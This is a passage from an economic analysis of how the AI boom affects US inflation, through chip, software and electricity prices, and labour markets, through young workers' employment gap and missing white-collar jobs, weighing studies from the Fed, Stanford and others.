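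That range, from zero to a full point, also shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of index. AI investment has grown for years, and inflation rose sharply after the pandemic for reasons that had little to do with AI, so the two would look related even if AI had no effect on prices. An average contribution of 0.2 points since 2007 seems too high, given how small the AI industry was for most of that time. Abo-Zaid also projects that AI could raise long-run inflation by a point or more over ten years, but a central bank that keeps to its target would offset such lasting pressure.

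His second result conflicts more directly with the government study. In industries whose workers do more analysis and information processing, producer prices rose 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster after late 2022, relative to other industries. This measures an industry's potential to use AI rather than its reported use, but the choice of years may matter more than this difference in measurement.

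Much of the conflict could come from how the studies treat 2022, since Highfill and Samuels count it as part of the AI period and Abo-Zaid counts most of it as part of the period before. Suppose that AI affects neither software prices nor factory prices, and that both rise by 3 percent every year, except that an energy shortage raises factory prices by 10 percent in 2022. Comparing 2022–23 with earlier years would show software price growth falling by 3.5 points a year relative to factory price growth. Comparing 2023–25 with 2018–22 would show it rising by 1.4 points a year. Both calculations would be correct, but the energy shortage would have caused both changes.

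Abo-Zaid cites a study in which European industries that adopted more AI had lower producer-price inflation, as in the American accounts. Overall, using AI seems somewhat more likely to have restrained prices than to have raised them, but the evidence is too weak to say by how much. There is much better evidence that building AI raises some prices.

### Chips, software and electricity

O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, a note from the Richmond Fed, lists price rises in products that data centres need or that contain AI:

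| Product | Price rise over a year | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and electronic components | 26.0% | April |
| Computers and related equipment, at the factory | 7.8% | February |
| Application software, at the publisher | 8.5% | May |
| Software and accessories bought by consumers | 14.5% | May |
| Engineering for power and utility projects | 7.3% | May |

All five were records, and the semiconductor data go back to 1984. Prices of switchgear, which controls the flow of electricity, were also rising at double-digit rates.

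The increases have since reached shops. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026), consumer prices for computers rose by almost 6 percent over the three months to October, an annualized rate of 25 percent. Smartphone prices rose by a record amount. Electricity prices rose by 0.9 percent in October, as data centres added to demand for power.

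*Goldman* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Manuel Abecasis, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, estimated in May that AI had added a total of about 0.3 percentage points over the previous year to core PCE inflation, which excludes food and energy. He expected a similar effect over the next 12 months. The bank also expected electricity costs to add 0.1 to 0.2 points to overall PCE inflation over the next couple of years. AI's estimated effect on core inflation in the consumer price index was only 0.1 points.

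Inflation in September was 1.6 points above the Fed's target, so on these estimates AI accounts for less than a third of the excess. Some officials emphasise AI more. In November the president of the Chicago Fed, Austan Goolsbee, said that AI investment was feeding inflation that he found "disturbingly high", according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026). Computer prices have risen quickly since Goldman made its estimate, so AI's effect may now be larger. But the war with Iran has also raised prices, for reasons unrelated to AI.

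Software is the most surprising item on the list, because AI has made programmers more productive and another copy of a program costs almost nothing. O'Trakoun calculates that consumer software alone added more than 0.15 points to PCE inflation in the year to May, though it makes up only a little over 1 percent of consumer spending. Lichtenberg reports, for example, that Microsoft raised the price of a personal Office subscription by 30 percent in January 2025, Adobe raised the price of a photography subscription by 50 percent, and Intuit raised the price of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45 percent, all after adding AI features.

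Statisticians don't adjust this part of the index for quality, so they count the whole increase as inflation even if the new version does more. The right adjustment depends on the buyer, because someone who uses the AI features every day may be getting a bargain, while someone who only types letters pays 30 percent more for the same thing. Neither buyer ends up with extra money to spend on something else. The price rises also suggest that customers find it hard to switch, since a company with close competitors would struggle to charge extra for features that some customers don't want.

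### How long the shortages could last

A price can stay high without adding to inflation. If memory chips rise 26 percent in price this year and then stay at that level, they add nothing to next year's inflation, although laptops still cost more. Goldman therefore expects AI's effect on inflation to go "up then down", as price rises from construction fade and productivity gains arrive. The argument about automation depends more on whether chips and electricity stay expensive relative to everything else.

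A shortage of factories probably won't keep chips scarce indefinitely. Manufacturers have good reason to build more factories at current prices, but each one takes years to build. Until the new factories open, supply hardly responds to price, and the extra money goes to existing chipmakers. The new factories could then produce a glut if growth in demand for data centres slowed. But if demand for computing kept growing as fast as factory capacity, chips could stay expensive for much longer, as in Restrepo's model.

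Electricity supply may take longer to catch up. American power production was flat for more than a decade, then grew by 2.5 percent in 2024 and 2.4 percent in 2025, and in March 2026 it was 3 percent higher than a year before, according to J.P. Morgan figures that Lichtenberg quotes. Consumer electricity prices were rising by 4.6 percent a year. More supply requires power stations, transmission lines and places to put the lines. Households pay for this shortage directly, whether or not they use AI, as ABC News' *Massive AI buildout poses inflation threat as consumers pay more for electricity* (2026) reports.

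For now, the boom has stopped technology goods from getting cheaper relative to wages, which had been one of the most reliable ways technology made workers better off. Thomas Carroll, an analyst at the investment bank Stifel, calculates that 2026 is the first year in 65 that technology prices have risen faster than wages. Some of the increase is still to come, because manufacturers of laptops, phones and cars have passed on only part of the higher cost of memory, according to J.P. Morgan's David Kelly.

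### Better products before cheaper ones

Another reason prices haven't fallen is that most firms have not used AI mainly to cut costs. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American executives for the Atlanta and Richmond Feds, which found that adoption was widespread but shallow. Executives thought AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains came mainly from new products and more demand.

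A firm that uses AI to improve its product, rather than to cut costs, has no savings to pass on as lower prices. Its customers may still benefit, and Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz stress that new products can create work directly. But neither effect is evidence for the argument that cheaper goods free up money to spend on other things.

Economists disagree about whether AI has raised productivity across the economy. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, conclude that the effect is still small and that the recent improvement in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks a large upward revision to the official figures shows the first signs of gains from AI. The Fed economists finished most of their analysis in June, three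 months after Imas wrote, and still weren't persuaded. AI may have contributed later, but because the improvement mostly began before it spread, faster productivity growth alone can't prove that it did.

### Unemployment and hiring

Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on jobs as small and somewhat mixed, with some signs of harm to early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the change to come later.

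Unemployment data show little sign so far that AI is displacing workers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence from Stanford's SIEPR, compares occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. These similar increases suggest a generally weak labour market. Only 5 percent of firms in a Census Bureau survey reported any effect of AI on employment, and they were evenly split between increases and decreases.

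SIEPR also cites research by the payments company Ramp in which firms that bought AI tools employed 10 percent more people two years later. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, separate AI's productivity effect on a firm from changes in its workers' tasks. A large enough productivity effect would make adopters grow. But growing firms are also more likely to buy new tools, as Raymond and Dillon found with GitHub Copilot, so the Ramp figure probably overstates AI's effect on employment.

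Even the job market for software developers has improved. SIEPR reports that job advertisements for developers have grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year, although they had fallen a long way before that.

### Young workers

The most worrying evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering millions of Americans to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed ones. By June 2026, young workers' employment in the highly exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

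Much of that 19 percent gap comes from growth in other occupations. Since November 2022, employment of young people has fallen by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the others, which leaves the ratio between them about 19 percent lower (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A young woman who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment in the first group and raises it in the second, so she widens the gap without being out of work. The gap therefore overstates how many opportunities have disappeared, though it is good evidence that they have shifted between occupations.

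Several findings suggest that AI contributed to the declines. They are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it as an assistant. Employment has fallen for young people in work that depends on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen for experienced workers in work that depends on practice. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for remote work and interest rates. Employers have mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissed more, and base pay has hardly changed.

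Other details point away from AI as the cause. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The previous version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) estimated a gap of 16 percent after allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring. With the newer data, similar estimates point in the same direction but depend more on technical choices. The paper describes its results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

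Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. The Fed began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between those dates. With extra controls for such influences, the decline among young workers becomes clear only in 2024. AI seems a poor explanation for the fall in hiring in 2022 but a fairly good one for the widening gap since 2024, by which time the models were much better and interest rates had stopped rising.

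If young people were losing work on a large scale, we might expect their unemployment rate to rise. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added almost two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

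These results are compatible with the payroll data. A graduate who can't get a job at a software company may take one in a shop, which lowers employment in exposed occupations and leaves unemployment unchanged. She may earn much less than she expected. Neither study tracks what work people take after failing to get the job they wanted, so neither shows how common this is.

### Have jobs moved to other kinds of work?

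In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, helped to found, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million such jobs, so the shortfall is between 4 and 5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. As in the payroll data, employers have mainly stopped hiring rather than laid people off.

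Compensation theory predicts a shift like this. But the shortfall depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Burning Glass and RAISE US themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The supply of workers has changed too. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, observed that both job creation and labour force growth had been near zero over the previous year. When a country's workforce stops growing, employment in many occupations will fall below its old trend even without AI.

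The 4.4 million new jobs in "the rest of the economy" include builders and factory workers as well as carers and cooks, so the total doesn't show how much hiring has moved towards labour-intensive services. Hiring can also rise for reasons other than cheaper software, since an ageing population needs more care and data centres need electricians. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *September's Jobs Data Will Reveal How Worried We Should Be* (2026), job growth weakened every month from March to the summer of 2026, partly because of the Iran war.

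The evidence on spending fits the argument less well than the evidence on hiring. Households can't have moved much money from AI-made products to personal services if those products haven't become cheaper for them. So far, the clearest movement of money is towards data centres. Carroll describes rising investment and slowing consumption. Horsley (2026), in *Inflation is still hot, fueled in part by the AI boom*, likewise credits AI with part of the rapid growth in the summer and early autumn.

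Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, proposes that governments use revenue from AI's productivity gains to pay for more work in care, education and public services, rather than wait for consumers to create the new jobs. He prefers this to cash payments because workers can demand better wages when employers compete for them. His proposal would shift jobs towards labour-intensive services through taxes instead of lower prices, so it would work even if software companies never passed on their savings.
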